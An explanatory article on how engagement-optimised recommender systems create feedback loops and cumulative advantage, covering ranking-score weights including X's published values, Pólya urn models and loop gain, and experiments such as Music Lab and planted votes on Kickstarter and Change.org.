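# Feedback loops and runaway popularity in engagement-optimised recommender systems

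## How a recommender turns past engagement into future exposure

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Music services use one to fill a listener's queue, video sites to pick what plays next, social networks to build a feed and shops to suggest products. Hardly anyone will rate every item, so platforms infer what people want mostly from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as plays, clicks, likes, shares and time spent.

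People can only engage with items they come across, and the recommender determines much of what those are. An exposure is one occasion when the system shows or plays an item to someone. Exposure produces engagement, and the recorded engagement determines later exposure. In *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of more than 180 papers, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) describe this feedback loop in three stages: the platform collects data from users, a model learns from the data, and the platform serves the model's results back to users. They warn that the loop can make popular items even more popular, because those items already fill more of the data. The strength of this effect depends on what happens at each stage.

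### One song through the cycle

Ana, a listener on a streaming service, gets a link from a friend to a song by a little-known band and plays it to the end. The service logs her account, the track, the time, how many seconds it ran, and perhaps what started it (a search, a playlist, autoplay). It also logs when a listener saves a song or skips it halfway. Researchers call such records implicit feedback, as distinct from explicit feedback such as a star rating, where the user states an opinion.

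From time to time the service retrains its model on the log. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the logged responses as closely as possible. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, slightly simplified, the training procedure minimises

error = (1/|D|) × Σ δ( f(u, i), r(u, i) )

where D is the set of logged pairs of a user u and an item i, f(u, i) is the model's prediction for that pair, r(u, i) is the logged response, and δ measures how far apart the two are. What the service would really like to minimise is the same average over every possible pair of listener and song, including the enormous number that have never met. The logged pairs are a poor sample of those, since earlier recommendations and the listeners' own habits selected them. A bigger log does not cure this. For the band's song the log may hold a few dozen rows, against millions for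 a hit, and an account with no row for the song has most likely never heard it. The missing row is no evidence of dislike.

A second listener, Ben, opens the app. Scoring the entire catalogue for him would take too long, so a fast first pass, called candidate retrieval, narrows it down. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article with a short technical account of social media feeds, says about 500 items remain after this step. A common method represents every listener and every song as a list of numbers and retrieves the songs whose numbers are closest to the listener's. Songs that the same people play end up near each other, so Ana's play moves the band's song slightly closer to the rest of her music. If Ben's history resembles hers, the song may become one of his candidates. If it isn't retrieved, it gets no score, even if it would have done well.

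A slower model then ranks the candidates. For each one, it estimates how likely Ben is to take various actions, and the platform combines those estimates into a single score. A last pass, called re-ranking, adjusts the list as a whole and might separate three songs by the same artist. The service plays Ben the top few. He finishes one, skips two and leaves the room during the fourth. The service logs these plays and skips alongside Ana's play for the next round of training.

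One play by Ana will rarely change anything. A few hundred plays from accounts with histories like Ben's could.

The loop that most worries people who study politics is longer than this one. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe it as running from what people engage with, to what the system shows them, to what they think, and back to what they engage with. They stress that the algorithm controls only the first link, and that evidence for the full loop is thin. A song can become popular without changing anyone's taste, as long as some of the extra people who hear it let it play.

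### The ranking score

Engineers commonly build the score as a weighted sum. For user u and item i,

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here a runs over the actions the platform tracks, P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that user u takes action a after seeing or hearing item i, and wₐ is the weight of that action. The model learns the probabilities from the log, but the company chooses the weights and can change them within hours.

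Suppose a music service tracks whether a listener finishes a song, skips it or saves it to their library, and gives finishing a weight of 1 and skipping a weight of −0.5. The table below uses invented numbers to show the predicted probabilities that Ben will take each action for two songs, and the songs' scores under two different weights for saving.

| | Finishes | Saves | Skips | Score if a save weighs 2 | Score if a save weighs 5 |
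|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Song B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

With the lower weight, song A scores 1 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.64 and ranks above song B. With the higher weight, B scores well above A. B ranks first whenever a save weighs more than 3.125. Ben and the songs haven't changed, but B now gets the exposure, so next week's log will contain more plays of B than it otherwise would have.

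Only the ratios between weights affect the order. If the service multiplied every weight by ten, every score would grow tenfold and the order would stay the same.

### Published weights at X

X (formerly Twitter) describes the score behind its For You feed as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. It published the weights on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). X has kept changing them, and the newest figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an early December 2026 thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code with the help of an AI model.

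| Predicted action | Weight, August | Weight, December | Multiple of a like, August | Multiple of a like, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86 | −79 |
| Report | −234 | −234 | −468 | −331 |

Mick points to the penalty for "not interested", which X raised four times between August and December. But X also raised the weight of a like, and the penalty is now slightly smaller relative to a like. The weight of a copied link did not change, so its value relative to a like fell by almost a third. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written about an earlier release, noted that platforms adjust such weights often, so any table of them goes out of date.

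In X's August release, each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. The weight on reports is very large so that they affect the score despite being rare. According to X, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the August weights give +0.01 for the like and about −0.005 for the report. After the release, many people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note to the code the next day to correct this.

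The sum therefore contains no count of past likes. Past engagement enters through the model, which learned its probabilities from the log, and through retrieval. By Mick's reading, a post's first like and its 32nd each give strangers another way to find it. Early likes also help decide which new post from an account with under 50,000 followers gets a trial around sixteenth place in strangers' feeds. The trial is a form of exploration, which means deliberately showing items with little recorded engagement to learn how people respond. It gives newcomers a chance they would not otherwise have, but it also gives a good deal of weight to very few clicks, and a group of friends could easily arrange 32 likes.

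It is uncertain how closely the published code matches the live site. Commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that outsiders cannot check, and Mick found at least one switch whose setting is missing from the public code. The code is good evidence of how such a system works, but weaker evidence of why a particular post did well on a given day.

### Playlists and what comes after them

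On a music service, tracks get much of their exposure through playlists, and who fills a playlist affects the feedback loop. Staff choose the tracks for an editorial playlist, and every subscriber hears the same ones. A recommender system fills algorithmic playlists and autoplay queues, usually afresh for each listener. In a mixed playlist, editors pick a pool of perhaps a few hundred tracks, and the software selects from that pool and orders the tracks for each listener. Listeners also make their own playlists, for themselves or for the public.

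These kinds of playlist influence one another. When an editor picks a song, the service logs the resulting plays, and the model may then recommend the song in places the editor never considered. User-made playlists serve as training data for automatic playlist continuation.

Playlist continuation is the task of predicting which songs should follow a given list. A service needs it when someone has put twelve songs in a playlist and wants suggestions for a thirteenth, or when an album ends and the service has to keep playing music. The simplest method counts which songs share playlists. Imagine a service with 100,000 playlists, of which 1,000 contain the song that has just ended. A worldwide hit appears in 250 of those 1,000, and an obscure track in 200, so a raw count ranks the hit first. But the hit appears in a quarter of all playlists, so it is no more common in these than elsewhere, whereas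 the obscure track appears in 20% of these and only 2% overall. Dividing the first share by the second gives 1 for the hit and 10 for the obscure track, which now ranks first. Modern systems learn such associations with neural networks and take the order of songs into account, but their designers must still decide how far to correct for general popularity. Without correction, the method contributes to popularity bias, the tendency of a recommender to give popular items more exposure than past engagement or users' tastes would warrant.

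The correction can be manipulated. Someone who wants an unknown track to follow a famous one can create a few hundred playlists that contain both. Because the unknown track appears in almost no other playlists, the ratio makes the link look very strong.

### What a play can mean

A logged play often means that the listener liked the song, as this section has assumed so far. But the listener may have been asleep or washing up, or may just not have stopped a track that autoplay started. A script may also have run the account with nobody listening. All of these cases can leave almost identical rows in the log. Skips are hardly clearer, since people skip songs they love when they have already heard them twice that morning.

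Chen and colleagues write that implicit feedback is only a partial sign of a positive response. Rank makes it even less reliable, because people tend to trust whatever is at the top of a list. An item that the system puts first will get clicks partly because of its position, and a model that treats those clicks purely as evidence of preference will put it first again.

On social media, engagement does not always indicate approval. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared each user's For You feed with the feed of accounts the user had chosen to follow. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to appear in For You. The researchers attribute this to people replying to posts that annoy them, which the ranking counts as interest.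 Music recommenders probably have less of this problem, as few people play a song through because it makes them angry, but their logs also record what users did without recording why.

Recommenders also respond to automated viewing. Stray and colleagues cite large studies of YouTube and TikTok in which researchers programmed bots to watch certain kinds of video, and the platforms then recommended more of the same to those bots. This result concerns only the bots' own recommendations and leaves open whether such plays change what other people see.

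Platforms try to make engagement signals more informative. In X's August code, according to the anonymous analysis *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whether a viewer lingered on a post adds nothing to its score, while each predicted second of lingering adds 0.004. X has since added labels for posts that solicit replies. It says these labels cancel the points for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this was already in force. A music service can do something similar by giving more weight to a track that a listener searched for and played in full than to the ninth track of an unattended queue.

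### A matter of degree

Brown quotes Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, who wrote in 2022 that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Their simplified formula for a social feed adds predictions of what the user will do: 1 times the probability of a like, 3 times that of a comment, 10 times that of a share and 4 times the expected viewing time. It then subtracts estimates of what the item is: 6 times the probability that the account is fake, 7 times the probability that the item is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait.

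X's code has many such additions. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account, and it lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, to 62.5% for the second and eventually to 25%. Safety filters can remove a post from non-followers' feeds but leave it in followers' feeds. As a last step, the software rearranges posts so that advertisements appear only beside suitable ones. A music service could similarly add a term for a paid promotion or subtract one for a costly licence.

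All of this can weaken the feedback loop or skew it in someone's favour, and it is difficult for outsiders to tell by how much. *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert group's report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, calls for platforms to disclose the input data and weights of their recommenders. Without the weights, outsiders mostly have to guess how strongly a service optimises for engagement.

### Where traffic gets in and where people can act

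Automated traffic is engagement generated by software rather than by a person choosing to watch or listen. Coordinated traffic is engagement that several accounts, human or automated, direct at the same item by arrangement. Either can enter the process at more than one step, and platform staff could in principle intervene at each step.

| Step | How traffic can enter or take effect | What a person could do |
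|---|---|---|
| Logging | Scripts or organised fans play the song | Decide which plays count |
| Training | The plays place the song near a chosen audience's music | Keep doubtful plays out of the training data |
| Retrieval | Arranged playlists tie the song to a famous one; a few likes open a new route | Check songs that suddenly become candidates |
| Ranking | Accounts that always finish the song raise its predicted finish rate | Change the weights, or hold the song back |
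| Serving | Ordinary listeners hear the song and add plays of their own | Listen to it before it goes to a larger audience |

The problem becomes hard to undo in the last row. Once the service has played the song to ordinary listeners, their plays are real, whatever brought the song to them. If the platform later deletes the scripted plays, the listeners' plays stay in the log, and the next model will learn from them.

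## The mathematics of cumulative advantage

The feedback loop can produce what social scientists call cumulative advantage, in which items already ahead gain faster because they are ahead. How far a lead grows depends on how strongly past plays raise the chance of another play. The simplest model of this is an urn of coloured balls.

### Pólya's urn

Eggenberger and Pólya introduced the urn model in 1923, and Pólya used it to describe the spread of infectious disease. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each step draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Applied to music, each colour is a song and each ball is a play. If two equally good songs have a and b plays, the next play goes to the first song with probability a/(a + b).

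Suppose two songs start with one play each. The next play is equally likely to go to either. If the first song gets it, that song leads 2 to 1 and gets the following play with probability 2/3. Its chance of getting both plays is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Its chance of getting neither is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one play each. All possible splits remain equally likely as plays accumulate. When the two songs have 100 plays between them, the first is as likely to have 3 of them as 50 or 97. If listeners had ignored the counts and tossed a fair coin each time, the first song would nearly always have ended up with close to 50.

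As plays accumulate, the first song's share settles at some value. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the standard result: over many repetitions, the final share x follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, with density proportional to

x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1)

If each song starts with one play, both exponents are zero and every final share is equally likely. Each song then has a 10% chance of ending with at least 90% of the plays, so the chance that one of the two identical songs gets that large a share is 20%.

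The share settles because each play matters less than the one before. The first new play moves a song from 1/2 to 2/3 of the total, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If both songs start with ten plays, the chance that either ends with more than 90% of the total falls below one in 100,000. A head start also matters less when both songs already have many plays. A song that begins with three plays against one has an expected final share of 75% and finishes ahead seven times in eight. If both songs had 100 plays, two extra plays for one of them would raise its expected share only to 50.5%.

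In the urn model, the probability of a sequence of plays depends only on how many plays each song got, not on their order. The urn therefore produces exactly the same statistics as a model without feedback, in which every listener chooses independently according to a fixed preference drawn from the Beta distribution at the start. This means researchers cannot tell from one song's play history whether it owes its share to early luck or to greater appeal. They can tell from repeated runs, which is why the Music Lab experiments, described in the next section, ran several copies of the same music market side by side.

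### Weaker and stronger feedback

In Pólya's urn, a song with 60% of the plays gets the next play 60% of the time. A real recommender might favour the leader more or less than that. To allow for this, raise the play counts to a power g:

chance that the first song gets the next play = a^g / (a^g + b^g)

| g | Chance of the next play for a song with 60 of 100 plays | Long-run result for equally good songs |
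|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | Shares even out |
| 1 | 60% | Shares settle at a random split |
| 2 | 69% | One song takes almost everything |

The last column follows from the middle one. Franchini (2025) compares the chance of the next play with the current share in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, a review of urns of this general type. At g = 0.5, the leader has 60% of the plays but only a 55% chance of the next, so its share tends to fall. At g = 2, it has a 69% chance, so its share tends to rise, which increases its chance further.

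When g is above 1, one song eventually gets every play, which is a stronger result than its share approaching 100%. To prove this, suppose a song with k plays waits a random time for its next one, on average 1/k^g days, regardless of what the other song does. The order in which plays arrive is then the same as in the urn. At g = 2, a song that starts with one play waits on average 1 day, then 1/4 of a day, then 1/9, and so on, for an average total of about 1.64 days. Each song would therefore get infinitely many plays in a finite time. One song reaches that point first, when the other has only a finite number of plays. At g = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so both songs keep getting plays.

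Pemantle credits this argument to Rubin. In a 2001 study of how neurons compete to grow, Khanin and Khanin used it in a proof covering powers below, at and above 1. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) treats feedback rules of almost any shape. If a song with k plays has weight F(k), one song eventually gets all later plays exactly when the sum of 1/F(k) over all k is finite. For F(k) = k^g, the sum is finite when g is above 1 and infinite otherwise.

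Franchini also connects the power rule to Bellina and colleagues' recommendation model, in which g is the strength of popularity bias. With one user and two items, their model reduces to the formula above. The full model also uses similarities between users, and a single share no longer describes it.

When g is above 1, the winner is random, but early plays mostly determine which song it will be. Gottfried and Grosskinsky review a formula that gives each song's chance of winning when two equally good songs already have many plays. At g = 2 and with 10,000 plays in total, a song with 5,029 of them has about an 84% chance of taking over, and a song with 5,058 has about a 98% chance. Losing songs still quite commonly pick up a few late plays when the winner is already far ahead, according to *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024).

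All of these results describe the long run, which can take a very long time to arrive. Franchini's equation for the share implies that, near an even split, the gap between two songs' shares changes roughly as n^(g−1), where n is the total number of plays. The total therefore has to grow about a thousandfold for the gap to halve at g = 0.9, or to double at g = 1.1. Over the life of a typical song, both cases would look much like g = 1, even though their final outcomes are opposite. Determining which outcome a service is heading for would require a very precise estimate of g from real data.

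### Why a top-ten list can freeze a lead

A smooth power of past plays describes a chart poorly. If the tenth song has 1,010 plays and the eleventh has 1,000, and a place in the top ten triples a song's weekly plays, then a 1% lead brings three times as many new plays. Near the cut-off, exposure rises far more steeply than popularity, as it does when g is above 1. Candidate retrieval has a similar cut-off, and position within a list also matters because people favour whatever is at the top.

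A ranked list alone does not push the leader's share of plays to 100%. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, studied systems in which each item's chance of success depends on the ranking and the item's own appeal, but not on the size of its lead. They proved that if a higher rank brings faster growth, the ranking eventually stops changing. Each item then keeps gaining at the rate that goes with its position. If the top position attracts 80% of plays, the leader's share settles at 80%. It rises further only if something else, such as autoplay, keeps adding exposure as the lead widens.

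The frozen order may also be wrong. In the model that Analytis and colleagues apply to websites, a person clicks on an item if they notice it and find it relevant. Suppose a weaker song is ranked first and a better one second, and listeners notice the first 90% of the time and the second 40% of the time. Of those who notice each song, 50% would play the weaker one and 60% the better one.

With the weaker song on top, 45% of listeners play it (0.9 × 0.5) and 24% play the better one (0.4 × 0.6), so the weaker song stays on top. With the better song on top, 54% play it and 20% play the weaker one. Both orders are therefore stable, and early luck decides which one takes hold. If listeners noticed the second position 80% of the time, 48% would play the better song there, compared with 45% for the weaker song on top, and the better song would eventually overtake it. A weaker song can hold the top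 position only when the difference in attention outweighs the difference in appeal.

### Loop gain

In an urn there is always a next play, and the only question is which song gets it. A band would also like to know how many plays will come at all. The following model of that is a deliberate simplification. It treats one song in isolation and assumes that every play has the same average effect:

R = further exposures per play × chance that an exposure becomes a play

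R is the loop gain, the average number of further human plays that one recorded play causes through recommendation. A seed of S plays causes S × R plays in the next round. Those cause S × R² in the round after, and so on. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink and add up to

further human plays = S × (R + R² + R³ + …) = S × R / (1 − R)

Suppose each play leads to 4 further exposures and listeners respond to 20% of them. R is then 0.8, and 1,000 seed plays cause 800 plays, then 640, then 512, and eventually 4,000 in total, not counting the seed plays. The table shows how much the total depends on the response rate.

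| Chance that an exposure becomes a play | R, with 4 exposures per play | Further plays from a seed of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 667 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 4,000 |
| 22.5% | 0.90 | 9,000 |
| 24% | 0.96 | 24,000 |

Going from 20% to 24% multiplies the result by six. When R is close to 1, a small change in how much listeners like a song, or in how often the service recommends it, has a very large effect on the size of its audience.

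R should include only exposures that the play itself caused. If the service would have recommended the song four times anyway, those four exposures do not count. R is therefore hard to measure, because the log records only the exposures that happened, not those that would have happened without the play. The formula also does not depend on the origin of the seed, so plays injected by software have the same effect as plays by fans if the recommender treats them alike.

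At R = 1, each round brings as many plays as the last, and above 1 each round is larger. With a 30% response, R is 1.2, and a seed of 1,000 would in theory produce 9 million plays in the fiftieth round alone.

R is only an average, though, and a small seed can die out even when R is above 1. Mathematicians call this a branching process, and Pemantle shows that Pólya's urn is one too, observed only at the moments when a play arrives. If R = 1.2 and the number of plays that each play causes follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts of independent events, the chain that starts from a single play dies out 69% of the time. With ten separate seed plays, the chance that every chain dies out is about 2%. Early plays therefore improve a song's position relative to others and also make it less likely that the song disappears through bad luck.

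### Saturation

Growth at R above 1 continues until the audience saturates, meaning that too few people remain who have not yet played the song. Assume that each person plays it at most once and that exposures reach members of the audience at random. When a fraction s of them have played it, that fraction of exposures has no effect, and the loop gain falls to

R × (1 − s)

Each round is larger than the last until this product reaches 1, which happens when s = 1 − 1/R. At R = 1.2 the turning point comes when a sixth of the audience has played the song, and at R = 2 when half has. Plays continue after that in shrinking rounds. Epidemiologists use the same assumptions for infections, and their formula for the final fraction z, starting from a small seed, is

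z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

In this model, a song reaches about 31% of the audience when the loop gain R is 1.2 and about 80% when R is 2, so even a song with a loop gain well above 1 can stop spreading before it reaches everyone.

The limit also applies below 1 when the audience is small. The 4,000 further plays in the earlier example cannot come from a scene of 3,000 people who each play the song once. But people replay songs they like, so plays can continue long after a music service has run out of new listeners.

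### Quality, fatigue, novelty, taste and new releases

Differences in quality are the easiest omission to repair. Multiply each song's weight by a number for its appeal, and let one song be 10% more appealing than the other. The results of Gottfried and Grosskinsky then give these long-run shares:

| g | Long-run share of the better song |
|---|---|
| 0 (past plays have no effect) | 52% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
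| 0.9 | 72% |
| 1 | Nearly all |
| Above 1 | Nearly all or nearly nothing |

Up to g = 1, feedback favours the better song and exaggerates its advantage, though this can take a long time. At g = 1, the better song's plays must grow about 2,000-fold before the weaker song's plays, as a fraction of the better song's, fall by half. Above g = 1, an early lead can outweigh quality. At g = 2, once both songs have many plays, the better song will almost certainly lose if the other has noticeably more than 1.1 times as many plays.

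Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, point out that items would differ in popularity even without a recommender, since some songs appeal to more people and some products are cheaper or better advertised. Anyone who assumes equal quality will wrongly attribute these differences to the feedback loop.

Fatigue acts on individual listeners. Someone who enjoyed a song the first five times may skip it the twentieth, so repeated exposures become less likely to lead to plays, and R falls. If the recommender keeps playing the song to the same people, its growth can stop before much of its potential audience has heard it. Recommending it to new listeners instead would keep R higher for longer.

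Interest in a release is often greatest in its first weeks, and a service may give new music extra exposure during that time. Suppose R is 1.6 in the first week and falls by a quarter every week after that. A seed of 1,000 plays then leads to 1,600 plays in the first week, 1,920 in the second and 1,728 in the third, but only about 590 in the fifth. Weekly plays rise and then fall without the song getting near saturation. Early plays matter more here than in the constant-R model, because a song that gets its first 1,000 plays in week four has missed the period when R was above 1.

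A song's spread depends on listeners' tastes. If each play generates 4 exposures, and 30% of exposures to jazz listeners lead to a play but only 2% of exposures to everyone else do, R is 1.2 among jazz listeners and 0.08 among everyone else. The song can then spread widely among jazz listeners but not beyond them. A personalised service is therefore closer to many overlapping urns than to one, and a song can dominate its genre while most users never come across it.

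Some people choose without regard to popularity. Suppose 20% of plays come from listeners who pick between two equally good songs by a coin toss, while the rest follow Pólya's rule. The shares then converge on 50% each, whatever the early lead, but the total number of plays must grow 32-fold for the gap between the shares to halve. Pemantle describes a more extreme version by Friedman, in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other. The colours still even out, but the total number of balls must grow by a factor of about 2^500 to halve the gap, so the evening out would never be visible. Platforms can deliberately add plays that don't depend on popularity through exploration.

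Other people avoid what is popular. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, simulated 50 items whose displayed average ratings influenced which item each user rated next, and let one malicious reviewer post false ratings. When a moderate proportion of users preferred items with low averages, they held back the bad items that the false ratings had promoted, but did less to return good items to the top. The false ratings did most damage when items had few honest reviews, much as an extra play matters most in a nearly empty urn. The simulation contained no real users, so it doesn't show how common this behaviour is.

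New releases keep any one song from holding a fixed share of plays for ever. Barabási and Albert's model of growing networks, which Pemantle reviews, can be described in terms of songs. Each new song arrives with one play and brings one more play to an existing song, chosen with probability proportional to its past plays. When the catalogue has quadrupled, an older song has on average doubled its plays, but its share of the total has halved. Old songs remain ahead of new ones, and a few have far more plays than the rest. At high play counts, songs with twice as many plays are about one-eighth as common.

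Whether newcomers as a group keep their share depends on how quickly they arrive. Franchini analyses an urn by Tria and colleagues in which every draw adds copies of the drawn colour, and the first draw of any colour also adds colours not yet in the urn. With one copy per draw and four new colours per first draw, half of all draws in the long run are of colours never drawn before. With four copies per draw instead, that fraction shrinks towards zero, although new colours never stop appearing.

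## Experiments on popularity among human audiences

People follow popularity even when no algorithm chooses for them. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment at Columbia University that measured how strongly they do so by running the same small music market eight times in parallel. The experiment used Music Lab, a website with no recommender system, where 14,341 people could hear 48 songs by bands that almost nobody knew. Most of the participants came from a site for teenagers.

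### Music Lab

Visitors saw a menu of band names and song titles. They clicked on a song, heard it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it for free. The site randomly assigned 20% of visitors to an independent group, which saw no information about other people's choices, and 10% to each of eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and visitors saw no counts from other worlds.

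The researchers ran the experiment twice. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a three-column grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column, ranked from most to least downloaded in the eight worlds and in random order for the independent group.

To measure inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S × Σₖ mₖ)

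where mᵢ is song i's share of all downloads and S is the number of songs. It is 0 when every song has the same share and about 0.98 when one of 48 songs has all the downloads. Their measure of unpredictability was the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over all songs. Two groups will differ a little by chance even if nobody influences anybody, so the researchers also split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and measured the average difference between the halves.

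In both experiments, songs' market shares were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and they differed more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Inequality and unpredictability were both higher in experiment 2. The researchers measured a song's quality by its market share in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, "but any other result was possible". Songs of average quality varied most in rank, and the best songs varied most in market share.

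The median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none, so each song got only about 17 downloads per world in experiment 1 and 21 in experiment 2. With so few downloads, a handful of early visitors could easily change the order of the songs.

Differences between the two experiments are harder to interpret than differences within each. Women made up 36% of participants in experiment 1 and 74% in experiment 2, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much. The bigger problem is that sorting the list put popular songs at the top, which helped them even with visitors who ignored the counts. Part of the extra inequality in experiment 2 may therefore come from position, which a recommender controls, rather than from a wish to follow the crowd.

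### Inverted rankings

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, brought 12,207 people to a similar music market and showed false download counts in two of its worlds. After a start-up period, they inverted the ranking in those worlds by swapping the songs' counts and list positions. The most popular song swapped with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on. Real downloads after that were added to the false totals.

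For most songs, the false popularity partly became real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the overall ranking did not stay inverted. Popularity matched appeal less closely than it did with accurate counts, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the list kept directing them to songs they liked less. Manipulated charts might reduce listening on a service somewhat in the same way.

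In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the data by following each swapped pair of songs. The swap had put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs. In all 20, the better song's share of the pair's new downloads was larger than its share of the false counts, and in most it was a majority. The swap had moved the top song to the bottom of the list, but among the later half of visitors it received more downloads than the song that had taken its place, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

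This is consistent with the original finding, because a weak song can be losing the lead that false counts gave it and still get more downloads than it would have with true counts.

### One vote on a comment

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a working news site rather than a purpose-built market. The site resembles Reddit, and its users vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive one artificial up-vote when they appeared, one artificial down-vote, or no artificial vote.

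MIT News reported at the time that a comment with a planted up-vote was 32% more likely than an untouched one to get an up-vote from the next person who saw it, and its final score was on average 25% higher. Planted down-votes attracted some further down-votes, but other users responded with up-votes that cancelled these out, so there was no similar lasting effect.

A planted vote might work simply by attracting attention or a friendlier set of voters. Taylor (2013), one of the three researchers, writes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the planted votes did increase voting in general. But the team found little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter, and concluded that some people had changed their opinion of the comment.

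Up-votes snowballed under stories on politics, business, and culture and society, but not under stories on economics, IT, general news or "fun". Duncan Watts, of the Music Lab team, asked whether the preference for positive votes was specific to this site. There is little reason to expect the same 25% effect for songs.

### Planted success on four sites

In 2014 van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil published experiments in which they gave early success to randomly chosen recipients on four websites. Healy's *success breeds success up to a point* (2014) quotes their results at length. The petition averages in the table below come from a follow-up study, *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016).

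| Site | Sample | What the researchers gave | Average later success without it | Average later success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 projects | A donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Wikipedia | 521 very active editors | An award | Fewer awards from other editors | More awards from other editors |
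| Change.org (petitions) | 200 petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

The counts of later successes exclude the researchers' own contributions. The effect on petitions was small enough to be due to chance. The effect was large on Kickstarter, where 70% of projects with a planted donation later attracted at least one other donor, compared with 39% of those without one.

The researchers also tested whether more initial support brings proportionately more later support. They gave new Kickstarter projects no donors, one donor or four, each contributing 1% of the funding goal. Other people then donated to 32%, 74% and 87% of the projects respectively, though the difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant. Based on the donation counts that van de Rijt reports for the same test, the first planted donor multiplied later donations by about 4.3,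 and the other three nearly doubled them again. On Epinions, reviews with four planted ratings did slightly worse than reviews with one. The planted donations had no detectable effect on how many Kickstarter projects reached their funding goal.

In Pólya's urn, a project with four donors would attract four times as many later donations as a project with one. The actual ratio was 1.91. If the power rule from the previous section applied here, g would be about 0.5, low enough for early leads to even out. This estimate is very rough, since the projects did not compete in a closed market and the ratio is uncertain. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025) describes the same field results as broadly consistent with urn-like models, because the planted success raised later success by a multiplier that stayed mostly stable over time. Both observations can hold,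 since one early donor can give a project a lasting advantage even though a second and third add much less.

Someone trying to buy popularity therefore gets the most for their money from the first vote or donation. Real users responded to it without being able to tell that it came from an experimenter.

### When the count is the only influence

Van de Rijt and colleagues designed the follow-up on petitions to detect even a weak effect. They posted 400 petitions of their own to Change.org, all calling for higher taxes on the rich, and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from students and staff who supported the petition. They kept the totals well below the level at which the site lists a petition as popular, so a higher count could persuade only people who had already found the petition.

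Excluding people who signed more than one of the petitions (one person signed 321), the averages were 0.47, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81 further signatures. The planted signatures had a real effect, but it took about 150 of them to produce one more. In an earlier laboratory study by Margetts and colleagues, which van de Rijt reanalyses, willingness to sign rose only from 62% when people were shown that fewer than 100 others had signed a petition to 67% when they were shown that more than a million had.

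It is unclear why a donation influenced people so much more than a signature. A donor has risked money, so a first donation may be better evidence that a project is worth backing. Kickstarter may also have shown funded projects to more people. Unlike the petition study, the 2014 experiment did not rule out this kind of extra exposure. Van de Rijt and colleagues expect feedback to be much stronger where early support also brings in new viewers.

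### Luck or quality

Salganik and colleagues concluded that hits are partly unpredictable in principle, because when people influence one another, the same songs and the same kind of audience can produce different hits. Experts who fail to spot a hit may therefore know the songs and the audience perfectly well.

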